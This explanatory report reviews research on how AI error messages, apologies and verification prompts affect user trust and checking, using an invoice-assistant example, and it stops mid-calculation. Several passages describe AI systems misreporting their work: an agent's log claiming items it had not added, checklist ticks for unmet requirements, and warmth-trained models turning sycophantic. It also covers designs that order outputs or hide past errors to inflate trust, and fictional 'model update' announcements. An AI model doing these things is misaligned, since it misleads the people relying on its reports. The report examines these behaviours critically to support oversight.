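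Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which adding an explanation to an AI system's answer made people rate the answer more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on it when it was wrong. This is better evidence than a survey because the researchers varied whether people saw an explanation. Asking the same chatbot another question is a weak check, but the drop in follow-up questions does suggest that people were more satisfied with the answer. An apology that explains the error could have a similar effect if the explanation makes the corrected total feel settled. However, the experiment tested explanations of answers, and people who read an explanation of a mistake also learn that the system can fail.

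Lowering trust does not reliably reduce reliance either. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, a message discrediting AI as a source made people trust it less in general, but specific false claims influenced their reasoning as much as before. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. However, they measured trust without changing it, so the link may partly reflect other differences between people, such as how much they enjoy hard thinking or how well they do at puzzles.

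This research gives more support to a strong link between trust and reliance than to one between trust and checking. A clerk who trusts the assistant less may check more, but may also reject more totals without checking them, or complain and pay as usual. Liu and colleagues saw something like this last response in the records of people using a chatbot with planted errors. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated over false material but still accepted it. Beth, the clerk, did the same when she paid a total that she thought looked high.

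## Do prompts to verify make people check?

If lower trust doesn't reliably make people check, designers could ask for the check directly. Requests to check leave the user with very different amounts of work, however. For the corrected invoice total of £4,130, an assistant could use any of these:

| Kind of prompt | Invoice example | What the clerk still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." | Decide whether to check, find the invoice, find the right line and compare |
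| Pointer to the doubtful part | "The second and third digits of the total were hard to read." | Find the invoice and compare two digits |
| Link to evidence | A link beside the total that opens the last page of the invoice | Decide to click, then compare |
| Required check | A payment button that works only after the clerk types in the total from the invoice | Read the invoice and type |

Of the clerks who paid the wrong total, Amir might have been helped by a general warning, Beth by the link, and Carl by the pointer. A designer can combine these prompts, for example by putting the link next to the pointer.

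### A chatty health assistant

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, ran an online experiment with 477 people that compared three of these approaches with no prompt. According to the Russian online newspaper *Век*, the participants were US adults aged 18 to 77 who thought they were trying out a new health assistant called Aida, but they all saw the same scripted conversation, in which false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of these claims was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

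Some participants met a chatty Aida that greeted them, made small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter. Others met a plainer version. Each participant also had one of four options for checking the information:

- no way to check
- a visible cue that did not lead to a check
- a button they had to click before they could continue
- a button they could click or ignore

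People trusted the chatty version more, even when its claims were false. They did not think it was more accurate or objective than the plain version, but they found it less cold and mechanical. Liao and Sundar say that the chatty style weakened the "negative machine heuristic", people's assumption that machines are rigid and incapable of human judgement. An apology might have a similar effect, although Aida never apologised.

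The explanation is less certain than the effect. In an earlier conference abstract that also reported 477 participants, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to social presence, the sense of being with another person.

The cue had almost no effect on trust, but accounts differ on what it looked like. McVerry, writing for Penn State University, describes a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, whereas *Век* describes a non-working button for checking the information. Depending on which is right, the study tested either a general warning or whether seeing a checking tool is enough, and in both cases the cue contained no information about ginger.

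People who clicked a working button to see whether evidence supported Aida's claims found the information much less credible and trusted Aida less. But only 61 of the 122 people who could choose whether to click did so. With a sample of that size, the true share of people who would click could be from about 41% to 59%.

Those 61 people may have been more sceptical from the start, so their lower ratings alone don't show the effect of checking. The forced group provides better evidence because everyone in it had to click, whether they were trusting or sceptical.

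The experiment tested checks only on false information, so a tool that made people disbelieve everything would have looked as good as one that helped them tell true claims from false ones. Liao and Sundar also measured what people believed, not what they would have done about a real illness.

### General warnings and uncertain wording

*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on search engines that use AI to write answers. This method varies several features of a case at once to see which of them affect people's choices. General cues to verify did not make people more likely to do so, and could even lead to less critical scrutiny. People were more likely to verify information when they doubted its accuracy.

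It is unclear why a warning would make people less critical. They may take it as a sign that the company is careful, or feel that reading it is a precaution in itself. Neither explanation would apply as easily to a message saying that two particular digits were hard to read.

People can also get used to a warning, for good reasons. Suppose one total in ten is wrong and a clerk obeys a warning that appears on every total. The chance that the first five checks all find a correct total is:

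0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So more than half of clerks would open five invoices and find nothing wrong, and some would start to ignore the warning. Liao and Sundar's participants had only one short conversation with Aida, which is too little to show whether people start to ignore warnings in this way.

An assistant can also express doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not certain about this total." Such a message is more informative to the clerk than a standing warning only if it appears more often beside wrong totals than beside right ones. After the drone's mistake, civilians kept more trust in it if it had given its advice with 70% certainty, but Kox and colleagues did not measure whether people checked that advice.

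*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an older experiment that looked at uncertain wording and checking together. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked people to answer medical questions and studied the effect of an AI system's expressions of uncertainty. Participants could consult other sources. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but overall accuracy was still lower than among people who had no AI. The result is mainly of historical interest because the study relied on participants to report whether they had searched, and the systems of 2024 were much weaker than today's.

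### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A "Web Search" button opened search results for the question, and a browser extension logged the pages people visited.

Most people checked on either every question or none. Of the participants, 82 visited a page that was not an AI tool on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did on some questions. Whether the chatbot's answer was right did not significantly affect whether people checked.

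People did visit these pages more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But that judgment wasn't a good guide, because it helped them when the chatbot was wrong but also led them to reject correct answers.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit non-AI pages (p < 0.001). This evidence for a link between trust and checking is stronger than the evidence against it from Pyae's survey, because the researchers logged the checks instead of asking about them. But they measured trust after the task, when some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

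The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Warmth did not significantly change how often people visited other pages. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high for the warm version (p = 0.030). Users of the warm version were not significantly less accurate on those questions, which is possible because each question had three wrong options, so people who disagreed with the chatbot could still choose another wrong answer.

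This suggests that a warmer apology could make people accept more wrong answers without making them check less. The evidence is tentative because warmth had no significant effect on agreement across all the questions (p = 0.077), and the chatbot was warm from the start rather than in response to a mistake.

The share of people who never checked is probably higher in everyday use. These participants had a search button on every page and knew that an extension was recording what they opened. The researchers also excluded anyone who copied all six of the chatbot's answers and finished in under five minutes.

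### Links that reassure without a click

The chatbot in this experiment linked to its sources, and the researchers made sure that the links in its initial answers worked. But only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited were pages it had linked to. People who wanted to check mostly found their own sources. This may be a good habit, since a chatbot that has misunderstood a question could also link to the wrong evidence.

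Links can make people more confident even if they never open them. *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post, describes a finding by Li and Aral that people trust AI-generated text more when it includes citations, even when they are wrong or invented. Knor and colleagues found that highly credible sources made people less likely to verify. It makes sense to check a reputable source less than an unknown one, but a source's name doesn't show whether the AI reported it correctly. An invoice number beside the total could reassure a clerk in the same way, but even if the invoice is real and the supplier is reliable, the assistant may have swapped two digits.

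### Better displays and false confidence

Even people whose task is to find errors can miss many of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent uses a web browser for someone. The system displays a trace, a record of the agent's steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

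The first study tested the existing display. Participants had the agent run three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

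Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries of it. In the second study, people used these summaries to judge whether an agent's finished work was correct.

| Summary | What it contains | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
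| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but also took longest. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks could explain some of the differences. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Judging the process is a poor test of an invoice assistant too, because the assistant can open the right file, find the last page and still copy the total wrongly.

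For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the original one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display | Standardised effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
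| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new display seems to have helped people find errors about 40 seconds faster, although the confidence interval includes zero. It did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right, though the confidence interval for this difference only just excludes zero.

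The new display usefully raised accuracy, but it did not help this group catch any more errors. Participants made 48 judgements with each display, and accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 correct) with the original display to 77.1% (37 correct) with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people might otherwise have rejected.

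Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green ticks may have contributed to people's false confidence. A tick appeared beside each requirement the agent recorded as met, even if the agent was wrong. An invoice assistant could mislead people in the same way by displaying "Total checked" after comparing its figure with its own earlier reading of the invoice.

Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error somewhere else, as Carl did. Pointing people to the right place can prevent this, but a wrong pointer could use up the time they are willing to spend checking.

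The researchers note that many participants could redo a task in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so the study may overstate how many errors people would catch with either display. With only 12 participants, it could also easily have missed a real difference between the displays.

A prompt only helps if people act on it and then find the error. Suppose clerks responded to half of all prompts, the rate at which Liao and Sundar's participants chose to check, and found errors as often as people did in this study:

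0.5 × (13 / 24) ≈ 0.27

The clerks would catch fewer than three of every ten wrong totals. Comparing one total with one invoice is much easier than reviewing an agent's work, so clerks who opened the invoice should do better. But if clerks ignored half of the prompts, they would catch only half of the errors even with perfect checking.

### Required checks and answering first

A required check makes people who ignore prompts check only if they can't complete it without looking. A clerk can tick a box labelled "I have checked this total" without checking anything. Asking the clerk to type in the total is better, but if the assistant's figure is still on the screen, the clerk can copy it.

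One solution is to hide the assistant's figure until the clerk has typed in the total from the invoice. Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they can accept an AI system's answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that future work add them to displays like theirs.

Answering first doesn't guarantee that people will stick to a good answer. In Colombatto's population quiz and Holbrook's experiment on identifying enemy combatants, people gave their own answers first but often switched when the system disagreed. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped.

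Participants in those experiments also had no way to settle a disagreement, whereas a clerk can look at the invoice again. Suppose the assistant gets 10 in 100 totals wrong, the clerk mistypes 15 in 100, and their errors are unrelated:

both right: 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

both wrong: 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015

At least one of the two figures would be wrong on about 23 or 24 invoices in 100. In nearly all of these cases the figures would differ, so the clerk would know to look again. An error would go unnoticed only if both figures contained the same mistake, which could happen on at most one or two invoices in 100.

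This catches errors very well, but the clerk has typed all 100 totals, so the assistant has saved no work. Having the clerk type every total would be hard to justify for £20 taxi receipts. It makes more sense for payments of several thousand pounds, where a company might already ask two people to enter the figure.

### Checking against a source that is no better

A person can check carefully and still reach the wrong answer if the second source is also wrong. In Yazan's experiment, neither visiting ordinary websites (p = 0.585) nor consulting other AI tools (p = 0.329) significantly predicted accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. This is less surprising because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results. Someone who searched could easily find a page with the same wrong answer.

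Yazan and colleagues also describe five experiments on false news by Aslett and colleagues (2024). Searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. This is a serious problem for general advice to "check another source", especially when the topic is new or disputed. The problem is smaller for invoices, because the clerk knows which document to consult.

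Checking one AI system with another has a similar weakness. In Yazan's experiment, people who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall (p = 0.008). But when the researchers analysed the chatbot's right and wrong answers separately, the benefit was significant only for the right ones. A second system that agrees with a correct answer can stop people from rejecting it, but it helps less if both systems make the same mistake.

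If two assistants each misread 10 invoices in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one. But if smudges make both assistants read the same wrong figures on the same ten invoices, the second will catch none of these errors, and a clerk will trust those ten totals more because the assistants agreed.

*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which 291 people tended to trust fact-checks by AI as much as those by humans. They thought AI was better at spotting suspicious language and humans were better at comparing evidence from several sources.

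*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 on 2,159 people in the United States. Participants saw 40 political news stories, half true and half false, and the fact-checks could make them worse at telling true stories from false ones. Current systems are far more accurate than ChatGPT 3.5, so the size of the problem may have changed, but even a generally accurate checker misleads people when it makes a mistake.

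An agent's own record of its work is an even weaker source. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two. A clerk would make the same mistake by comparing the assistant's total with a payment form that the assistant had filled in. The two figures would match even if they were wrong, so the prompt should refer the clerk to the supplier's original invoice.

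## How much wording matters beside performance and repeated errors

People who favour apologies and people who favour verification prompts both assume that the wording of an error message matters. A third view is that people judge a system mainly by what it does, so wording has only a small effect that soon wears off. A clerk who catches a wrong total will go back to using the assistant if the next 20 totals are right and stop using it if several are wrong, whatever message it shows in between. Topoglu's experiment fits this view, because Pepper lost more than half of its influence once it began making mistakes.

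The best evidence for the third view is a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert. It pooled 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared a robot's attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that the attempts raised trust, but that Esterwood considers the effect too small to be "practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best, so the average effect may understate what a good apology can do.

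A small effect would also explain why single experiments disagree. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) reviewed earlier work on robots and listed three studies that found apologies repaired trust and three that found they did not. If an apology raised trust by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 171 people (the average in the meta-analysis), split evenly between an apology and silence, would find a significant effect only about a quarter of the time.

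### After three mistakes

In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes, whereas most experiments on trust repair stop after one. The robot responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, depending on the participant's group. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people took part and the robot made three mistakes.

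By the end, none of the messages had fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored belief in its benevolence, or good intentions, about equally well. Denials were consistently the least effective. Cameron and Naderi similarly found that, after a single mistake, an apology improved a robot's perceived warmth more than its perceived competence.

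But full restoration is a demanding standard. If three mistakes lowered a rating by two points and an apology raised it by one, the apology would fail to meet that standard even though it reversed half the loss. Full restoration would also often be unjustified. If three of the next ten totals are wrong, a clerk whose trust in the invoice assistant was 0.90 after 18 totals should end up at 0.83 (25/30), whether or not the assistant apologizes.

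Esterwood and Robert worry more about people who give up on a robot that has improved. They advise making sure a robot has mastered a new task before it tries to win back trust. A promise is especially risky if the fault remains. Tabatabaei cites work by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

It is less clear that messages lose their effect with each new mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which attempts to repair trust changed it significantly only after the second mistake. Denial can sometimes work. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that justifying a mistake, promising to do better and denying the mistake all worked for a robot in a game.

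### Repeated faults, varied faults and silence

A robot that keeps making the same mistake may seem more dependable than one that makes different mistakes. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) tested this in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* with 54 people, who each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place flat pieces on a printed outline. The robot made a mistake in three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where another piece belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece. For 18 people it made the same mistake each time, and for the other 36 it made all three.

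Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure. Whether later failures were the same or different had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.36). People thought the robot was less intelligent when its second failure was of a new kind than when it was a repeat, but the difference was barely significant and had disappeared by the third failure. The evidence that consistent failures do less harm is therefore weak.

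The idea still makes sense for oversight. A clerk whose assistant always swaps digits knows what to look for, but has to check everything if the assistant swaps digits on Monday, reads the wrong page on Tuesday and confuses euros with pounds on Wednesday.

What the robot did after a failure had a clearer effect. Each person experienced three responses:

- It said nothing and carried on.
- It said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised for any trouble and asked the person to make any fixes needed.
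- It named the fault, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, corrected it.

After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot significantly more when it gave either spoken response than when it stayed silent (p < 0.001 in each case). Trust did not differ significantly between the vague apology with a request for help and the full explanation with a correction. After a freeze, which most people thought less serious, none of the responses made a significant difference to trust.

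This result fits poorly with the third view, because a robot that had corrected nothing regained trust by speaking. The vague message is also similar to the invoice assistant's "apology plus prompt", and the result suggests that a system can ask for a check without losing much trust. One participant found the message's instructions "very clear", but another took the request to mean that the robot could not fix the problem.

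Silence may have looked especially bad here because the researchers had told people that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes. It also left some people unsure what to do next. Misplaced pieces caused confusion about who was at fault, and one participant said the mistake "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". A clerk who sees a total that differs from their own could have the same doubt, and a message admitting the error would settle it. Tabatabaei and colleagues measured trust and perceived intelligence, but did not report whether the request made people inspect the puzzle more carefully.

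### What a later success can do

People can regain confidence in a robot even if it says nothing. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

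The first video showed a success, a failure, or a failure immediately followed by a success. The table gives the average change in people's scores from the bet before this video to the bet after it.

| What the robot did | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then binned the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
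| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Made no mistake | | +1.31 |

An immediate success seems to have undone most of the damage. After two more videos of successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. People who had first seen an uncorrected failure were still less confident than the others (3.88 compared with 4.58), which was reasonable because they had seen the robot fail in one of the three videos.

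These results show that performance can restore confidence. They don't show that it works better than an apology, because no group received one. The successes were also easy to see. Anyone can see a bottle drop into a bin, but a clerk has to open an invoice to learn that a total is right.

### The errors that cost the least trust

People lost the most confidence in robots that visibly struggled and the least in robots that smoothly did the wrong thing. The evidence that the failures differed in their effect on confidence is suggestive rather than strong (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correcting for multiple tests). Worryingly, throwing away someone's reusable flask did not lower confidence in the robot at all, though it is arguably worse than failing to pick up a bottle. Of the people who saw this, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table.

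An AI system's most harmful errors often resemble the flask error. An assistant that can't open a file fails obviously and delays the clerk by a minute, but one that copies the total from the wrong invoice produces a plausible figure that could cost hundreds of pounds. If people react to assistants as they did to this robot, they will lose confidence after the failure to open the file but keep it after the wrong total. A message pointing out the wrong total would then alert the clerk to an error that the assistant's smooth performance hides.

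People also care about why a system did something. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared explanations that presented harmful behaviour as an error with ones that presented it as a choice. Error explanations repaired people's views of a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while choice explanations repaired only views of ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. This gives companies a reason to describe a deliberate decision as a malfunction. For example, a company might save money by having its assistant read only the first page of each invoice. If the assistant then missed a total on a later page, "I misread the invoice" would be better for trust than the truth, but it would hide that every long invoice needs checking.

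Other work separates honesty from competence. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), failures of integrity mainly damaged moral trust, while failures of competence damaged trust in the robot's performance. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly broke people's trust and then tried to repair it with a message. Moral violations did more harm to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. The most effective repair was compensation, an offer to make up for the damage, which fits the third view fairly well.

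The right tone may also depend on how serious the error is. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, predict that a joke will help after a late delivery but may backfire after a robot fetches the wrong box. Their experiment, planned for 160 people, has no results yet. Every group will hear an apology, so the experiment will compare humorous apologies with ordinary ones but won't show whether either is better than none.

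### Same accuracy, different messages

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by keeping performance the same and changing only the message. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) did this in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, an earlier experiment with 300 people and a simulated AI system. Half of the participants judged the system's labels for shapes, and the other half judged its labels for animals. Some items were familiar, such as circles and cats. Others were obscure animals or invented shapes, so people had little idea whether the labels were right.

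The system got 80% of the first ten items right, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, it either apologised, denied being at fault, promised to do better, said its model had been updated, or gave no message. The table compares each group's final trust in the system with that of the group that got no message, in points on a seven-point scale. The differences for apology, promise and denial come from subtracting the published comparisons between groups from one another.

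| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the model update did significantly better than no message. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but its advantage over no message could have been due to chance. Pareek and colleagues therefore went beyond their evidence when they concluded that apologies effectively restored trust.

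Announcing a model update had a large effect by comparison. Trust had fallen by 0.74 points for shapes and 0.70 for animals when accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%, and the announcement's effect on trust was about as large as that fall. This contradicts the claim that wording hardly matters, but it supports the underlying idea that people care about performance, since they responded most to a message that gave them a reason to expect better performance.

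The announced model update was also fictional, and accuracy improved equally for every group. Trust after the announcement ended up above its original level, although accuracy had only returned to 80%. A company could get the same benefit by announcing an update that fixed nothing, at least until users noticed. How long that would take is unknown, because no group's accuracy stayed low. One participant who had forgiven the system after its apology lost trust again when it failed to recognise a cow.

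Pareek and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with each label, but compared the messages' effects only on trust ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people who read about the update accepted more wrong labels.

### When a small effect still matters

Even a brief effect on trust can let errors through. A clerk who opens an invoice only if the risk of an error is above one in eight will stop checking if an apology brings trust back from 0.86 to 0.90, while a clerk who gets no apology will keep going. If one in ten of the totals is wrong, the second clerk's estimate of the risk after *n* more checks is:

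(3 + 0.1*n*) / (21 + *n*)

This falls to one in eight when *n* is 15, and the second clerk then stops checking too. The apology has therefore led to 15 fewer checks, which would have caught one or two wrong totals on average. Missing those errors would hardly matter on taxi receipts, but it could matter a lot on invoices, one of which could be for £50,000.

When errors are rare, users also take much longer to learn from a system's performance that its message was misleading. Suppose an assistant announces a fix for swapped digits that doesn't work. If it swaps digits in one total in ten, the chance of 20 totals in a row without a swap is only about 12% (0.9²⁰), so a clerk who checks will soon find out. If it swaps digits in one total in a thousand, the chance of 100 totals in a row without a swap is about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). The clerk could check for months and still have almost no evidence about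 whether the announcement was true.

An average can also hide large differences between people. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, people who were generally more trusting were more receptive to apologies. Esterwood and Robert's work on mind perception found that apologies worked better on people who thought a robot could have feelings. If these people already trust a system too much, an apology that does little on average could have its largest effect on the users who most need to check it.

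People who can't judge an output still look for signs of performance. Pareek's participants judged labels for unfamiliar items no better than chance, but their odds of agreeing with such a label were about 1.6 times as high if the system had just labelled a familiar item correctly. Relying on that sign is sensible if the system is about equally good at familiar and unfamiliar items. But a clerk who knows the office rent may see an AI assistant get it right every month and then trust it with handwritten invoices from new suppliers, which it reads much less well. The performance the clerk has seen is then misleading, and a message stating the assistant's error rate on handwritten invoices would be a better guide.

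## Designing error messages for both continued use and oversight

A company that sells an invoice assistant can learn within days whether clerks rate it well and keep using it, but can't see the wrong totals that clerks paid without noticing, because nobody reported them. If its designers compare two error messages by ratings and usage, they will tend to choose the one that keeps clerks comfortable.

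Judging error messages by the number of errors users report can favor the less useful message. Suppose an AI assistant gets 50 of 1,000 payment totals wrong. When its message apologizes, clerks find and report 10 of the errors. When its message shows them where to look, they find and report 30. The second message stops 20 more wrong payments, but it also triples the number of errors in the company's records, so a manager who judged messages by that number would go back to the apology.

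### A warmer style can add errors

Instead of adding an apology to each error message, a company could make the whole system friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that this can make the answers worse. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions with known answers.

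| Type of question | Average rise in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the typical effect on plainly worded questions.

Retraining can damage a model whatever the style, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused most of the damage. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

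The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a wrong belief with their question. This matters for error messages because a user who disputes an answer is also stating a belief. Suppose the assistant correctly reports a total of £4,130, and a clerk who has misread the invoice insists it is £4,310. A warm assistant might be more likely to apologise and replace the right total with the wrong one.

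Ibrahim and colleagues did not test apologies or disputes over earlier answers, and the models they used are well behind current ones. Warmth training left scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests about the same, except for the smallest model's general knowledge score, so it might not affect copying a total. But a company that ran only those tests would have missed the other errors.

A designer can avoid some of this risk by having ordinary software add "Sorry" to a correction after the model has produced it. Adding the word at that point can't change the figure in the correction, whereas training or instructing the model to sound sorry might. This is an inference from the study, but the precaution is easy to take.

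### Finishing on a good result

Designers can also raise or lower trust by changing the order in which people see a system's results. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 364 people imagined being either military operators or social media moderators and saw an AI system classify 14 images. Some saw no mistakes, while the others saw the system flag one harmless image as dangerous. This mistake was either mild or severe and came first, last or at a random point.

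Trust was lowest after a severe mistake at the end, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 after a mild one at the end. Among people who saw a mistake, its timing had a significant effect on trust (p = 0.047). In theory, a late mistake deserves extra weight only if the system may be getting worse. If the system's reliability is constant, the clerk's beta calculation gives 14/16, or about 0.88, after 13 right answers and one wrong one, wherever the mistake came.

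The evidence is modest. The experiment's 16 groups averaged about 23 people each, and all the significant differences between pairs of groups were in the military setting. The researchers do not list a significant difference for the most useful comparison, between a severe mistake at the start and the same mistake at the end.

Freel and colleagues suggest that a system could exploit this effect by giving its less accurate outputs early and finishing with accurate ones. They did not test this, but they note that it could happen unintentionally if a company trains a system to maximise engagement. They list six design patterns that deserve scrutiny, including putting accurate outputs last, ending with a confident summary and hiding past errors.

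Suppose an invoice assistant corrects three totals early in a batch and ends with the confident summary "All 40 invoices are ready to pay." A better ending would be "I read 40 invoices. I corrected three totals and could not read two others clearly. Please open these five before you pay." The researchers also recommend keeping a chronological record that nobody can alter, so an auditor can see what the clerk saw and when.

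### Building the message

A good error message should give the clerk everything needed to deal with the mistake and little else. Suppose the assistant's log shows that it swapped two digits while copying the total and copied the VAT (sales tax) in the same step. The table shows how to build a message from these facts. "Inferred" means the step follows from the arguments and evidence so far, but no experiment described here tested it.

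| Step | Invoice example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State the error and correct it | "The invoice total is £4,130, not £4,310." | Tested: belief in a chatbot's false claim fell after a correction |
| Give the cause, if known | "I swapped two digits when I copied it." | Tested for trust and liking, but not for checking |
| Say what else may be affected | "The VAT may be wrong too." | Inferred |
| Point to what to check | "Please compare both with the last page before you pay." | Partly tested: a checking button helped people reject false claims, but not after an admitted mistake |
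| Keep regret short | "Sorry." | Regret tested for liking; the best length is inferred |

Put together, and with a link to the last page, the message would be:

"Sorry, the invoice total is £4,130, not £4,310. I swapped two digits when I copied it, so the VAT may be wrong too. Please compare both with the last page before you pay."

The apology comes first so that the message ends with the task. Ending with the apology might suggest that the matter is closed, though this is also an inference. One word is probably enough, because in Cameron's and Naderi's experiments an apology improved a robot's perceived warmth more than its perceived competence. Naderi and colleagues kept their robot's apology brief to suit building sites, but they did not compare it with a longer one. They also report that trust changed more, but for less time, among younger participants, and that older participants were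 the most cautious. The study had only 30 participants, which is too little evidence to justify giving different age groups different messages.

The assistant can deliver the correction itself, since Sen and Lee's chatbot was no less persuasive after correcting itself, and its trust ratings were higher than when the correction came from elsewhere. It should give the correction as soon as it finds the error. The request to check should appear again beside the payment button. Robinette's robot guide had more influence when its message appeared at the moment of choice, and a request to check might work the same way. If the wrong total has already gone into a payment form or a report, the message should list those places too.

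The cause needs the most care. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has any record of what went wrong, so the cause should come from a log or from a person who has investigated. When nobody knows the cause, the message could be:

"Sorry, the invoice total is £4,130, not £4,310. I don't know why the first figure was wrong. Please compare every amount with the invoice before you pay."

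This gives the clerk more work, which is appropriate because any of the other figures could be wrong. The message should mention a fix only if someone has tested it.

### Which outputs to check

Even a very clear prompt costs the clerk time. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a person who checks a wrong output notices the error 80% of the time. If clerks check 300 outputs at random, they will see about 15 of the errors and catch 12. If they check 600, they will see about 30 and catch 24:

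300 random checks: 50 − (15 × 0.8) = 38 errors left

600 random checks: 50 − (30 × 0.8) = 26 errors left

The extra 300 checks catch 12 more errors, or one for every 25 checks. Now suppose the assistant can pick out 200 doubtful outputs that contain 60% of the errors. If clerks check only those, they will see 30 errors:
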